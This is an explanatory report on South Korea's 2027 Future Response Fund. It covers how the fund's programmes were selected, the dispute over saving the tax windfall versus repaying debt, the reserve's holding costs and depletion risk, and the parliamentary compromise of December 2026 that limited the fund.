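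The 21 national universities could decide how to use the "future talent growth" money within their own long-term plans. Flagship universities would get an average of 50 billion won and the others 20 billion. Students on internships would earn 2.3 million won (about $1,700) a month, half from the state and half from the company. The scholarships would cover the full tuition of 60,000 first-year students at regional national universities and help 10,000 students at private ones.

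The ministry's labels "new" and "existing" are only a rough guide. It calls the scholarships new, although it had 80 billion won for them in 2026, and calls a lifelong learning programme existing, although the programme's budget would rise from 0.8 billion to 23.5 billion won. By the ministry's count, entirely new programmes make up 2.4 trillion of the 4.9 trillion won and existing ones 2.0 trillion.

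The existing programmes seem to have come from the special account for higher and lifelong education, which would shrink by 2.1 trillion won in 2027, almost exactly the amount they would receive from the fund. Universities and adult learners would still gain overall, but by less than the size of the new account implies.

The ministry's list includes nothing for primary or secondary schools, so the coalition of education groups that had asked the fund to pay for them got nothing from the fund's largest education budget.

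### How the government chose the projects

The government announced the fund on 5 July and approved the draft budget eight weeks later. In that time ministries proposed projects and the budget ministry reviewed them. 이 reports that 125 of the fund's 131 pure spending projects, a category that presumably leaves out loans and investments, went into the draft either with at least the amount the proposing ministry had requested or as additions to the requests. The budget ministry reduced or rejected at most six.

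The review was surprisingly mild, given that the ministry had just abolished 2,100 other programmes. The figure counts projects regardless of size, so a deep cut to one large project would barely change it. Officials may also have settled the amounts informally before the ministries filed their requests. But the mild review fits Financial News' warning in July about projects labelled "future" or "regional".

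The Office for Government Policy Coordination, which coordinates policy between ministries under the prime minister, did not provide a second check either. It had no record of separate consultations with the budget ministry about the fund, according to *162조 미래대응기금 '부처 갈등' 와중에… 국조실, 기획처와 협의 '0건'* (김 and 김, 2026). The prime minister's office replied that the budget ministry and the other responsible ministries had led the work.

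Some of the planned spending is hard to defend. *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은* (김, 2026) cites a report that the fund's plan included 5.67 billion won for official residences for ministers and vice ministers, and 100 billion won for special allowances and incentives for staff of public institutions. Together these items are only about 0.2 percent of the programme money, so the larger concern is that they passed a review meant to select investments in the country's future.

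### Investment or ordinary spending?

Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, argued that the general account and the other funds already paid for welfare, administration and defence, and that the Future Fund would concentrate on four areas. On 26 August, an official from the presidential office said it was irresponsible for a government to spend heavily when tax revenue was high and stop when it was low, iNews24 reported. The official wanted money for regional growth, the megaprojects, young people and seven technologies the government calls "SEED".

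The bill's definition of a suitable project covers support for youth, growth industries, regions, and education and talent that is "aimed at raising the nation's potential growth rate", the pace the economy can sustain without overheating. A child allowance can qualify if the government expects it to raise the birth rate or help children become more productive adults. Such effects are possible, but they take decades and are hard to measure, so the definition excludes very little.

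Kim Woo-cheol, a tax professor at the University of Seoul, told 임 and 이 that the rural basic income was a typical income subsidy and hard to describe as preparing for the future. Kim would rather pay for young people's training than add to their savings. Kim Jung-sik, an economist at Yonsei University, warned that cash support leaves less money for new industries and technologies, and said the government should plan for when tax revenue falls.

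The People Power Party had itself promised birth and marriage payments in election campaigns. One of its members on the Assembly's finance committee accepted one-time payments but expected monthly ones to become unmanageable. The party also objected to financing the payments from the fund instead of the general account. Another member called the whole fund a way of saving up for a basic income.

임 and 이 also point out that the seven cash programmes would get 1.6 trillion won more than the fund's four programmes for AI competitiveness. This comparison makes the fund look more like a welfare programme than it is. The whole growth account has 14.2 trillion won, twice as much as the cash programmes, and the ordinary budget pays for more AI projects.

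The number of existing programmes the fund would pay for is a better reason for doubt. When the fund takes over the child allowance, it frees the 2.5 trillion won that the allowance cost the ordinary budget in 2026. Ministries can use that money for something else, so the windfall still ends up supporting ordinary spending.

The old programmes also fit badly with the government's timetable. The presidential official did not expect the fund to be permanent and spoke of projects that could show results within three or four years. Under the planned age limit, a child born in 2027 could receive the allowance until about 2039.

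## Save the money or repay debt: the dispute from August to November 2026

Under the September draft, the state would put 104.4 trillion won (about $78 billion) into the Future Fund's reserve in 2027, while the general account would borrow 100.1 trillion. That month, Segye Ilbo found broad agreement that the windfall should go into some kind of "fiscal reservoir". The dispute was over whether the state should save the money while it was still borrowing.

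### The case for borrowing less

The People Power Party raised the objection before the draft budget was out. On 24 August Woo Jae-jun argued that the government should first use the windfall to repay existing bonds, since it planned to issue a record 130 trillion won in new ones in 2026, Financial News reported. The next day Bae Jun-young, the party's ranking member on the Assembly's finance committee, said the National Finance Act already requires the government to pay local governments and reduce debt first, according to Financial News' *Massive Investment, Including a Future Fund, in a Super Budget* (2026).

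However, those rules apply to a year-end surplus, and most of the 2027 windfall would never become one. An anonymous finance ministry official complained about this on the ministry's internal message board on 28 August. The official called above-trend revenue an artificial concept that let the government get round the rules for surpluses, and wrote that a fund that starts with the question of how to spend the money was a "future extinction fund". The official wanted the state to repay debt first and, if money ran short later, to pass a supplementary budget and sell bonds again.

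Korea Economic Daily, which reported the post, also quoted replies from colleagues. One official compared the fund to taking out a loan in the name of future generations and mocked President Lee, who had said in June, in effect, that paying off the national debt would be foolish. Anonymous posts are weak evidence of the ministry's official position, and the two ministries had become rivals after the split. But a finance ministry official who had once worked on the budget agreed with the main point, saying that the time to repay debt is when revenue is strong and the economy is stable.

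By late September, members of the Assembly were arguing over whether the fund amounted to *bittu* (빚투), slang for investing with borrowed money (김, 2026, *적자국채 100조 찍고 104조 적립…미래기금 국회서 '빚투' 논란*).

The most prominent criticism came on 26 November, six days before the vote, when fifty-two current and former presidents and members of ten economics and public finance societies called for a full review of the budget and the fund. According to Segye Ilbo, economists had not issued a joint statement of this kind since 2003, when they called for pension reform. Kim Woo-cheol, head of the Korean Association of Public Finance, said the state was borrowing 100 trillion won to build a fund of the same size.

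The economists wanted the government to cut spending until it ran a surplus, and to save only from that surplus. *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* (여, 2026) reports that they also challenged the budget ministry and the National Assembly Budget Office to a public debate before the vote.

The draft budget supports their concern about spending. The reserve would exceed the general account's borrowing by only 4.3 trillion won, so the state would save little on net in a year with 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue. If that revenue disappeared and spending stayed the same, the gap would be about 154 trillion won, or 4.9 percent of GDP.

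Only lower spending or higher taxes would close this gap; using the reserve to repay debt would not. Hwang Sung-hyun, an economist at Incheon National University, made a similar point after the vote, saying that in a good year for taxes a government can spend a little less and use the difference to repay debt or save (박, 2026, *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*).

### The government's replies

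On 26 August an official from the presidential office conceded that using the windfall to reduce borrowing was "not entirely wrong", according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026). But the official worried that if revenue fell back in 2028, the government would have to sell well over 100 trillion won of bonds, iNews24 reported. The official did not think such swings made for stable debt management.

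A simplified example helps to test this argument. Suppose the ordinary budget is 100 trillion won short in both 2027 and 2028, and a windfall of 100 trillion arrives only in 2027:

| Trillion won (invented) | Bonds sold in 2027 | Bonds sold in 2028 | Reserve at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow less now | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Save now, draw on the reserve in 2028 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Use half the windfall each year | 50 | 50 | 0 |
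| Save now, keep the reserve | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ignoring interest, debt minus savings rises by 100 trillion won in every case. As the official said, borrowing less now makes bond sales jump in 2028. But saving the whole windfall and then using it to replace borrowing makes bond sales fall by just as much. If the aim is steady bond sales, the government should spread the windfall over several years or leave the reserve alone.

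On 22 October the budget ministry warned that putting the entire windfall into debt repayment or spending could shock the bond market and the public finances, 이데일리 reported. Bond markets benefit from a steady supply because pension funds and insurers buy government bonds to match their long-term obligations, and other borrowers' interest rates follow government bond yields. But even if the state borrowed nothing extra, it would sell bonds to replace maturing ones, and the national debt would stay above 1,400 trillion won.

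Moderately lower bond sales might even help the market. In August, the brokerage Korea Investment & Securities expected that a smaller increase in treasury bonds would ease upward pressure on yields, according to Asia Business Daily's *If Budget Is Set Below 820 Trillion Won... Reduced Government Bond Issuance*.

President Lee argued to the cabinet in August that the state should invest if spending 100,000 won today could create 1 million won tomorrow. This is a good argument for projects with very high returns, but it does not justify the reserve, which would be held in financial assets and earn a few percent a year.

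Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's fiscal planning aide, answered the 52 economists on social media the same day. Ryu wrote that the 104 trillion won was a financial asset of the state, not "money that disappears," and that an analysis that counted debts should count assets too. Ryu was right about the accounting. The national debt would rise by 106 trillion won in 2027, as the economists pointed out, but the state would also own 104.4 trillion won of new assets. Still, the state loses money if an asset earns less than the interest on the debt, and the reserve offsets debt only until the government spends it.

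Both sides could also cite the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At a budget hearing on 30 October, Jung Tae-ho, a Democratic Party member, said the head of the IMF had praised the fund as a suitable way to combine fiscal and monetary policy, Segye Ilbo reported. The IMF liked the idea of a buffer against falling revenue. But it warned against using volatile revenue for permanent or fixed spending, and the draft fund included a large amount of such spending.

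Kim Hak-soo of KDI wanted the government to show that a separate fund brought greater benefits than repaying debt or selling fewer bonds. Kim proposed estimating how much ready money the state needs and what it costs to hold, then setting clear rules in the law for saving, investing and withdrawals.

### The Budget Office's analysis

*미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율"* (여, 2026) describes the National Assembly Budget Office's review of the 2027 budget, which contains some of these estimates. The draft would place 103.4 trillion won of the reserve with "non-monetary" financial institutions, broadly those other than the central bank and commercial banks. Only 1 trillion won would go into the Public Capital Management Fund, which lends to the general account.

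Meanwhile, that fund would sell bonds to lend the general account 100.1 trillion won. So one part of the state would hand financial institutions about as much money as another part borrowed from investors. The Budget Office warned that this could be inefficient.

Borrowing had also become more expensive. The average cost of new treasury bonds was 2.66 percent in 2025 and 3.76 percent in the first nine months of 2026. It passed 4 percent in June and reached 4.25 percent in September. The government's minimum target return for the reserve was the yield on three-year treasury bonds, about 3.8 percent.

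The Budget Office suggested two ways to use part of the reserve to reduce borrowing:

- **Transfer the money to the general account.** The state sells fewer bonds and pays less interest, but the Future Fund gives up the money and has less for a later shortfall.
- **Deposit the money in the Public Capital Management Fund.** The state also sells fewer bonds, and the Future Fund can ask for the money back.

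The deposit seems better because the Future Fund keeps its asset, but the Public Capital Management Fund would already have lent the money to the general account. If the Future Fund wanted a large deposit back in a slump, the state would probably have to sell bonds to repay it. The Budget Office therefore wanted officials to match deposit terms to likely withdrawal dates and keep enough cash outside the arrangement for emergencies.

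As an example, the Budget Office took 30 trillion won that the fund might not need for emergencies. At the 4.1 percent interest rate assumed in the budget, the state would save 1.23 trillion won (about $920 million) a year:

30 trillion won × 4.1 percent = 1.23 trillion won

This figure covers only the saving on debt. The state would also give up what the 30 trillion won could have earned, which at a return of 3.8 percent is 1.14 trillion won a year. That leaves a net gain of just 0.09 trillion won a year, or about $68 million. The interest bill in the budget would fall by the gross saving, but the state would be better off by only the net gain.

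Setting aside 30 trillion won would also leave more than 74 trillion won in the reserve. That would cover the 2023 tax shortfall of 56.4 trillion won, but not the 2023 and 2024 shortfalls combined.

### What the reserve costs to hold

The yearly cost of saving instead of borrowing less is:

Reserve × (interest rate on the bonds − return on the reserve)

The table applies this to the 103.4 trillion won that the draft would place with financial institutions, using borrowing costs from September and October 2026. A minus sign means the state makes money.

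| Return on the reserve | Yearly cost if bonds cost 4.07 percent (October) | Yearly cost if bonds cost 4.25 percent (September) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1.62 trillion won | 1.81 trillion won |
| 3.0 percent | 1.11 trillion won | 1.29 trillion won |
| 3.8 percent | 0.28 trillion won | 0.47 trillion won |
| 4.25 percent | −0.19 trillion won | 0 |
| 5.0 percent | −0.96 trillion won | −0.78 trillion won |

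The 52 economists did the same calculation with October's borrowing cost and the 3.85 percent return that the government had used as an example. They put the loss at more than 200 billion won a year.

If the reserve earns the government's minimum target return, the cost in the table is at most 0.47 trillion won (about $350 million), or less than 0.1 percent of total state spending. The cost rises quickly if the reserve earns less, as it might if the government kept most of it in cash.

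Even the 0.47 trillion won may overstate the loss, because the borrowing cost is an average that includes long bonds, while the target return is a three-year yield. Long bonds usually pay more to compensate investors for tying up their money for longer. If the government used the reserve to sell fewer three-year bonds, it would save only about 3.8 percent in interest, and the loss at the minimum target would be close to zero.

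However, selling fewer bonds could lower the interest rate on the bonds the state still has to sell. For every 100 trillion won of bonds, a drop of 0.1 percentage points saves 0.1 trillion won a year. The table leaves this effect out.

### What ready cash is worth in a downturn

The holding cost works like an insurance premium, since keeping the money lets the government cover a sudden fall in revenue without selling bonds at a bad time. Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026) reports that budget minister Park Hong-keun asked in a radio interview on 8 September whether the state would not have to pay higher interest the next time it issued bonds if it used all the money to repay debt.

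The value of this insurance depends on how much a slump would raise the interest rate on the state's bonds. Suppose the state holds the reserve for five years, at a cost of 0.45 percent a year, and then uses it instead of selling new five-year bonds. The state breaks even only if the rate on those bonds would have been at least 0.45 percentage points higher than the rate on bonds sold today. If the slump comes after one year, a difference of 0.09 points is enough.

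Recent interest rates do not support Park's argument. The state paid an average of 2.66 percent interest in 2025, when tax revenue was weak, and more than 4 percent during the boom. Central banks usually cut rates in a recession and raise them when inflation is a risk, so a government that borrows in its own currency can often borrow at lower rates in bad times. Annual interest on 100 trillion won of bonds would be about 1.6 trillion won lower at the average 2025 rate than at the September 2026 rate.

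If foreign investors sold won and South Korean bonds together in a financial crisis, yields could jump just when the government needed money. This is more plausible in South Korea than in many rich countries because a chip slump could hit exports, share prices and tax revenue at once. A reserve would be most valuable then, if the government had kept it in assets it could sell without a large loss.

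Ready cash also saves time, because the government needs a supplementary budget to borrow more. It avoided one in 2023 by drawing on the currency fund. With the Future Fund, it could cover a shortfall without a new vote, but some lawmakers distrusted the fund because of this speed.

Low debt is also a form of insurance, because it lets the state borrow more in an emergency. It has no holding cost, but it works only if lenders are willing to lend and parliament agrees in time. A sensible policy would probably save enough cash for the first months of a crisis and reduce debt so that the state can borrow for the rest of it. The Budget Office's proposal comes close to this, and it is easier to defend than using all the money for either saving or debt repayment.

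### Who invests the reserve, and in what

In the radio interview, Park said the government would earn more by investing the reserve in shares, bonds and similar assets than it paid in interest on its own bonds.

When borrowing costs more than 4 percent and three-year government bonds yield 3.8 percent, the government can earn more than its borrowing cost only by taking some risk. It could buy riskier bonds, longer-term bonds, or shares. "Non-monetary" financial institutions can invest in any of these, so the draft plan does not show how much of the reserve would go into shares.

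Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, told 박 that the plan amounted to borrowing money to buy shares and putting taxpayers' money into risky assets. Hong would rather reduce the national debt first and set money aside for future pensions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government puts 30 percent of a 103.4 trillion won reserve into shares that return 7 percent a year on average, and the rest into assets that earn 3.8 percent. The reserve would earn about 4.8 percent a year on average, leaving the state about 0.5 trillion won a year after paying 4.25 percent interest on its bonds. But if share prices fell by 40 percent, the reserve would lose 12.4 trillion won, more than 20 years of that gain.

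A pension fund can wait decades to recover such losses, but a stabilisation fund may have to sell during the slump. The government could take more risk with money it does not expect to need for many years, but that is also the money it could most easily use to borrow less.

The fund did not yet have its own investment organisation. On 27 November, Park said the government would consider temporarily placing the reserve in the public funds' investment pool (연기금투자풀), Segye Ilbo reported. The pool invests spare money for public funds and institutions. It would manage the reserve until the Future Fund had a stable system for managing its assets, according to Newspim.

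Keeping the fund in the pool temporarily makes sense because the government designed the fund in a few months. But the pool's professional managers cannot decide how soon the government will need the money. If officials promise high returns without setting aside a safe portion for emergencies, the managers will face the same conflict between earning returns and keeping cash available.

### How long the windfall could last

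The Budget Office expects 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027, according to 임. That is 9.3 trillion more than the government's forecast. It expects more above-trend revenue in 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The estimate draws on the government's own medium-term fiscal plan as well as the Budget Office's forecasts, so the government cannot easily dismiss it as too pessimistic.

Above-trend revenue could disappear even while tax revenue stays at a record, if officials move the base of the benchmark forward to a boom year. Without that change, a benchmark that starts at about 390 trillion won in 2027 and grows by 6.1 percent a year would reach about 440 trillion in 2029. Domestic tax revenue would have to fall to that level, about a fifth below the amount expected for 2027, before the above-trend revenue disappeared.

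SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, which is more optimistic than a forecast of falling tax revenue, though chipmakers have an interest in sounding confident. Because corporate tax lags behind profits, a steep drop in revenue in 2029 would require profits to fall by late 2028 or early 2029. That could happen even during a shortage, because prices can fall from an extreme peak while supply is still tight. The company's long-term contracts cover 2027 and 2028, the two years when the Budget Office expects above-trend revenue.

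In November, doubts about AI investment made investors less confident. On 23 November the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, said the government was preparing to use its stock market stabilisation fund if necessary. Lee still expected AI investment and South Korean growth to remain strong (Jun, 2026, *Korea ready to deploy market stabilization fund if conditions warrant*).

Two months earlier, the Korea Times editorial *ED $562 bil. gamble on chip boom* had argued that the budget relied too much on an assumed chip and AI boom. The opposing sides disagree mainly about the years after 2028. Chip forecasts that far ahead have a poor record, so a prudent budget would not depend on the optimistic ones.

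### Programmes that cost money every year

The Budget Office classed 21.2 trillion won of the draft's 45.4 trillion won in programme spending as likely to recur, including the child allowance and the youth savings scheme. If the fund received no above-trend revenue in 2029, the programmes in this category alone would cost almost 5 percent of that year's benchmark revenue.

A review for the Assembly's finance committee looked at where the programmes came from. It covered 129 spending projects, 여 reports:

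| Origin of the project | Share of programme spending |
|---|---|
| Existing project, moved unchanged | 40.1 percent |
| Existing project, moved and reorganised | 17.2 percent |
| New project | 42.7 percent |

Existing programmes can be temporary and new ones permanent, but many of the projects that moved unchanged already have recipients who expect the money next year. One item in the growth account would put 350 billion won towards electricity discounts for groups such as vulnerable households, which KEPCO had previously paid for. The reviewers did not dispute that the households needed help, but they questioned whether the discounts belonged in an account for economic growth.

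Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, had warned against such commitments at a forum on 27 August. According to Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026), the economist wanted to use the windfall for growth-supporting infrastructure and a reserve, and to avoid welfare and other spending that is hard to stop. At the same forum, Park Seong-hoon, who led the budget ministry's task force for the fund, also said the money should go to productive and capital spending. The draft budget five days later was much less strict than they had recommended.

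A government can finish an infrastructure project and start no new ones, although roads will still need repairs and research centres will still need staff. A child allowance has no natural end, and cutting it in a recession would hurt families when they most need it.

### Would the fund run dry?

By early September critics were warning that the fund could run out in four to five years. The table uses the draft figures to test this warning, starting with the reserve of 104.4 trillion won at the end of 2027 and leaving out investment returns. The 80 trillion won of new revenue is an assumption, about half of the 2027 windfall.

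| Reserve at the end of the year (trillion won) | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 45.4 a year, no new revenue | 59.0 | 13.6 | Empty | Empty |
| Spend only the recurring 21.2 a year, no new revenue | 83.2 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 19.6 |
| Spend 45.4 a year, 80 of new revenue in 2028 | 139.0 | 93.6 | 48.2 | 2.8 |
| As in the row above, plus 40 for a tax shortfall in 2029 | 139.0 | 53.6 | 8.2 | Empty |

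With no new money, the reserve would run out in 2030, the fund's fourth year. A second good year would make it last until early 2032. The warning is therefore reasonable if spending continues at the draft level, but the outcome it describes is avoidable. Returns of 3.8 percent would add about 4 trillion won in the first year and less as the reserve shrank, so they would not make it last much longer.

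The last row is the most troubling, because a chip slump could cause a tax shortfall when the programmes have already spent much of the reserve.

Budget minister Park Hong-keun rejected the warning in the September interview. He said only about 45 trillion won would go into programmes at first and the rest would stay in the fund. He believed the finances would be fine "through the year after next", which is as far as the government had forecast revenue for its plans. The government would then slow the growth of total spending to 9, 7 and 5 percent.

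If those rates apply from 2028 to 2030, total spending would rise 22 percent, from 820.9 trillion won to about 1,005 trillion. Domestic taxes growing at their trend rate of 6.1 percent a year would rise 19 percent over the same three years. Even with the promised slowdown, spending would therefore grow faster than trend revenue until 2030, and the government would still have to borrow or draw on the reserve.

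The final budget has a larger reserve and less programme spending than the draft, so the money should last longer. The final reserve of 129.2 trillion won would cover 3.3 years of programmes at 39.0 trillion won a year with no new revenue, compared with 2.3 years under the draft. But part of the difference comes from moving programmes to other budgets, which will have to keep paying for them after the windfall ends.

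The budget ministry has not estimated these later costs. It said in September that it could not yet reasonably forecast how much extra money expanded and new programmes would need, Yonhap reported. Any estimate of when the fund will run out therefore depends on guesses about the cost of its programmes and the price of memory chips.

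## Parliament's control of the fund and the December 2026 agreement

The National Assembly votes on the Future Fund's spending plan every year, along with the budget. From August 2026, the parties argued about how far the government could depart from that plan after the vote.

### The "purse"

The opposition called the fund *ssamjitdon* (쌈짓돈), money in a small purse that its owner can spend without asking anyone. At a hearing of the Assembly's budget committee on 24 August, People Power Party members also warned that the fund could become a permanent supplementary budget. Democratic Party members supported its aims but also asked the government to respect the Assembly's right to review spending, according to 박 (2026), in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요*.

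In Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026), a People Power Party official said that even a supplementary budget of 1 trillion won needs a government speech to the Assembly, approval by two committees and a vote of the full chamber, but that government officials could move similar sums within the fund without any of these steps.

The government's bill would have let it change spending on each main item by up to 30 percent. This is South Korea's limit for "financial funds", while the limit for ordinary "project funds" is 20 percent, so the government appears to have classed the Future Fund as a financial fund. A Democratic Party official told Financial News that the bill simply followed the existing standard, but said the government should explain whether the Future Fund was really the same kind of fund.

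The Future Fund's spending is mostly easier to predict than a financial fund's. Financial funds guarantee loans, for example, so their payments depend on how many borrowers default, which nobody can plan a year ahead. The Future Fund mostly pays grants, subsidies and allowances, and ministries know roughly what those will cost. Supporters also argued that officials need to react quickly because AI and chips change so fast. That argument is better, but it mainly concerns the growth account.

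The bill also made the planning and budget minister both head of the fund and chair of the council that reviews its management. For most funds, the ministry in charge has to consult the budget ministry before it changes a main item, but for the Future Fund the two would be the same ministry.

The People Power Party's members on the finance committee attacked this arrangement on 3 September (김, 2026, *국힘 "162조 미래대응기금은 '李 저수지'⋯법안 철회해야*). They called the reserve a "blank cheque" for 104 trillion won, because the government wanted to settle the reserve's target return, what it could invest in and who would be responsible for losses only after the law had passed. They also complained that the public had only four days to comment on the bills.

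### Three years to spend a subsidy

A fund can normally carry spending over into the next year only if officials have already signed a contract or made a similar commitment, and something unavoidable then prevented payment. Yonhap reported that the bill dropped the commitment requirement for subsidies from the regional account and allowed them to be carried over for a second year. The government could therefore pay a 2027 subsidy in 2029 even if it had not committed the money by the end of 2027.

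A budget ministry official said the clause was copied from a similar one for the special account for balanced regional development. The ministry would still have to tell the finance minister and the state auditors how much it carried over.

This is sensible for a delayed road project, but it makes the Assembly's yearly vote less informative. Members decide on next year's money in early December, before anyone knows how much of this year's money will be left.

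### The committee's review and the ministry's case

The finance committee's autumn review of the bills had warned of unstable revenue, wide government discretion and weak control by the Assembly, Segye Ilbo reported. Unstable revenue makes the other two problems worse, because officials are more likely to change the plan during the year when revenue swings a lot, and the Assembly does not vote on those changes.

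The budget ministry had already answered some of this criticism at the forum on 27 August. Park Seong-hoon, the head of its task force, did not deny that the fund lacked the clearly defined purpose of other funds. But Park argued, according to Financial News, that the fund's strength was its ability to save money for later years, which the general account cannot do. This is a good answer to the worry about unstable revenue, since saving in good years is the usual remedy. It has little bearing on Parliament's control, because a fund can save money and still require a vote before officials change how they spend it.

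In September, Segye Ilbo reported calls for a rule requiring the Assembly to approve major changes to the fund's purpose. A percentage limit, by contrast, restricts how much an item can grow but not what ministries do with the money in it.

The People Power Party wanted more than that. Its September statement called for a legal cap on the fund's size, an end date, the removal of the 30 percent clause and the withdrawal of both grant reforms. The party also wanted above-budget revenue to pay down government debt first.

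### The autumn re-estimate

On 30 September, while the Assembly was reviewing the draft, the finance ministry revised its revenue estimate, adding 56.2 trillion won (about $42 billion) of above-budget domestic taxes to the money at stake. 임 reported that 5 trillion won of this would reduce borrowing and 10.8 trillion would go to local governments. The Future Fund would get up to 40.4 trillion won, or 72 percent, depending on shortfalls in other accounts and funds.

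Yonhap pointed out in September that a larger fund could also give officials more programme money to adjust on their own. This did not happen in the 2027 budget, because the parties put much of the extra money into the reserve and cut programme spending.

The re-estimate also helps test a warning that Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute gave at the August forum. Rhie said that above-budget revenue is a forecasting failure, and that a fund that collects it would reward the government for failing. The government could deliberately underestimate revenue and build up the fund as "private troops" beside the "regular troops" of the general account.

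Leaving revenue out of the forecast would reduce the amount that reaches the fund if the government divided the money as it did in 2026. If it correctly forecasts 10 trillion won of above-trend revenue, the whole sum goes into the fund. If it leaves that sum out of the forecast, the 2026 division would give local governments 1.9 trillion, put about 0.9 trillion towards lower borrowing and leave at most 7.2 trillion for the fund. But the money would arrive after the Assembly had voted on the year's plan, and a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny might accept the smaller amount.

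### The agreement of 2 December

The floor leaders of the two main parties, Han Byung-do of the Democratic Party and Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, met on 1 December, the day before the budget deadline. iNews24 reported that the parties' budget committee negotiators and the vice minister of planning and budget joined the talks in the afternoon, but they still could not agree.

The People Power Party had demanded that the Assembly cut the entire fund, according to Segye Ilbo. The Democratic Party has a majority, so the opposition could delay the fund and bargain over its terms but had little chance of stopping it. The leaders signed a compromise the next morning. 이 (2026), in *여야, 825조원 규모 2027년 예산안 합의… 미래대응기금 신설*, and 박 (2026), in *내년 예산 정부안比 4.1조 순증…미래기금 자체변경 20%로 축소*, give the main terms:

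- The state would spend 825 trillion won (about $619 billion) in 2027. The parties cut 6.2 trillion won from the draft and added 10.3 trillion, and the Future Fund would pay for the net increase of 4.1 trillion.
- The government could change the fund's main items by 20 percent without a vote, instead of 30.
- The fund's law would include a legal basis for repaying government bonds from the reserve.
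- The government would reduce its new borrowing by another 5 trillion won.

The Future Fund is subject to the same 20 percent limit as an ordinary project fund. The Assembly refused to give the government extra freedom, but it gained no special control even though the fund is unusually large. The reported terms do not cap the fund's size or set an end date.

Repaying bonds does not count towards the 20 percent limit. Without this exemption, officials might have needed a new vote to repay bonds, which was what the opposition most wanted. But the law permits repayment without requiring it. The concession was also small because the Democratic Party's spokesperson, Shin Hyun-young, had already listed bond repayment among the fund's uses on 22 August, as 신 reported.

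### The votes

The Assembly voted late that evening. It passed the budget by 181 votes to 34 and the amended fund law by 158 to 95, with 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The 95 votes against the law suggest that many People Power Party members opposed the fund even though their leader had signed the agreement. The presidential office still thanked both parties for passing the law together, iNews24 reported.

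The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party objected to the procedure. Its floor leader, Kim Joon-hyung, said the committee had in effect stopped reviewing the fund bill. He said disputed programmes had gone to a small group of negotiators that keeps no minutes, and the leaders of the two big parties had settled the rest in private, 조 reported. If Kim is right, the two big parties negotiated stronger parliamentary control largely off the record.

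### Draft and final figures

The news agency Newsis published the final figures the next morning, in the report by 박 on experts' reactions to the budget:

| Trillion won, unless stated | Draft (September) | Final (December) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | 162.3 | 201.5 | +39.2 |
| Programme spending | 45.4 | 39.0 | −6.4 |
| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 | +24.8 |
| Reduction in new borrowing | 12.5 | 17.5 | +5.0 |
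| National debt in 2027 | 1,519.8 | 1,509.5 | −10.3 |
| National debt, percent of GDP | 48.3 | 48.0 | −0.3 points |

The extra cut in new borrowing accounts for only about half of the fall in the national debt. The other half may come from the 5 trillion won of above-budget revenue that the government set aside to reduce borrowing. If so, the government cut borrowing twice by the same amount, once for 2026 and once for 2027.

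In the draft, programmes, reserve and lower borrowing added up exactly to the size of the fund. In the final version they add up to 185.7 trillion won, which leaves 15.8 trillion. 임 mentions three amounts that could fill the gap:

| Possible use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Net increase in the state budget | 4.1 |
| Support for the Housing and Urban Fund, a state fund for housing | 5.0 |
| Money for the programmes that moved to other budgets | 6.9 |
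| Total | 16.0 |

The total is close enough to be plausible, but the breakdown is unconfirmed. The housing fund took over one of the programmes that moved, so the last two amounts may overlap. 임 also describes the 5 trillion won for housing as coming out of the reserve, so it may still be part of the 129.2 trillion.

### What left the fund and what came in

Eleven programmes moved out of the fund. The reports by 임 and 박 name five of them:

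- The child allowance and the payments for births and marriages moved to the general account.
- The rental homes for young people moved to the Housing and Urban Fund.
- The relocation of public institutions from the capital region also left the fund.

In the draft, the child allowance and the payments for births and marriages cost 3.8 trillion won, almost half of the 7.8 trillion in cash-like support that critics had found. The parties thus accepted part of the argument that a fund for a temporary windfall should not pay for permanent allowances. One critic told Newsis that the transfers showed nobody had checked whether these programmes needed the Future Fund.

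The largest known of the five programmes added is 1 trillion won for repairing old primary and secondary schools. This was a gain for the education groups, because the Ministry of Education's list for the draft education account had included nothing for such schools. The amount is about 3 percent of the 33 trillion won that schools lost in 2027 through the change in their grant.

The accounts changed very unevenly. The People Power Party's September statement put the draft's actual spending on regions and education at 17.9 trillion won, which makes it possible to compare the two versions without the money held back:

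| Programme spending (trillion won) | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| Growth industries | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Regions, and education and talent | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Total | 45.4 | 39.0 |

The youth account lost more than half of its money, but young people and families will still receive most of these payments from other budgets. The account for growth industries is now the largest of the four, whereas the regional account was the largest in the draft.

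The Assembly also added spending elsewhere. *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (Oh, 2026), an article on the government's website, reports that jobs, consumer finance and housing will receive a combined 2.9 trillion won under three "livelihood" projects. Other increases pay for nursery fees for children up to the age of two, nursery meals for older children and an allowance for war veterans. Many of these costs recur every year. The parties moved some permanent allowances out of the fund's programmes, then used the fund's savings to pay for a budget increase that includes other permanent allowances.

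### What 20 percent means in practice

The draft contained 4.7 trillion won for advanced South Korean AI models. If the final plan keeps this amount as one main item, officials can raise or cut it by 940 billion won (about $705 million) without a vote:

4.7 trillion won × 20 percent = 0.94 trillion won

Under the original limit, they could have changed it by up to 1.41 trillion won. 임 notes that critics still call the fund a "purse" because its main items run into trillions of won.

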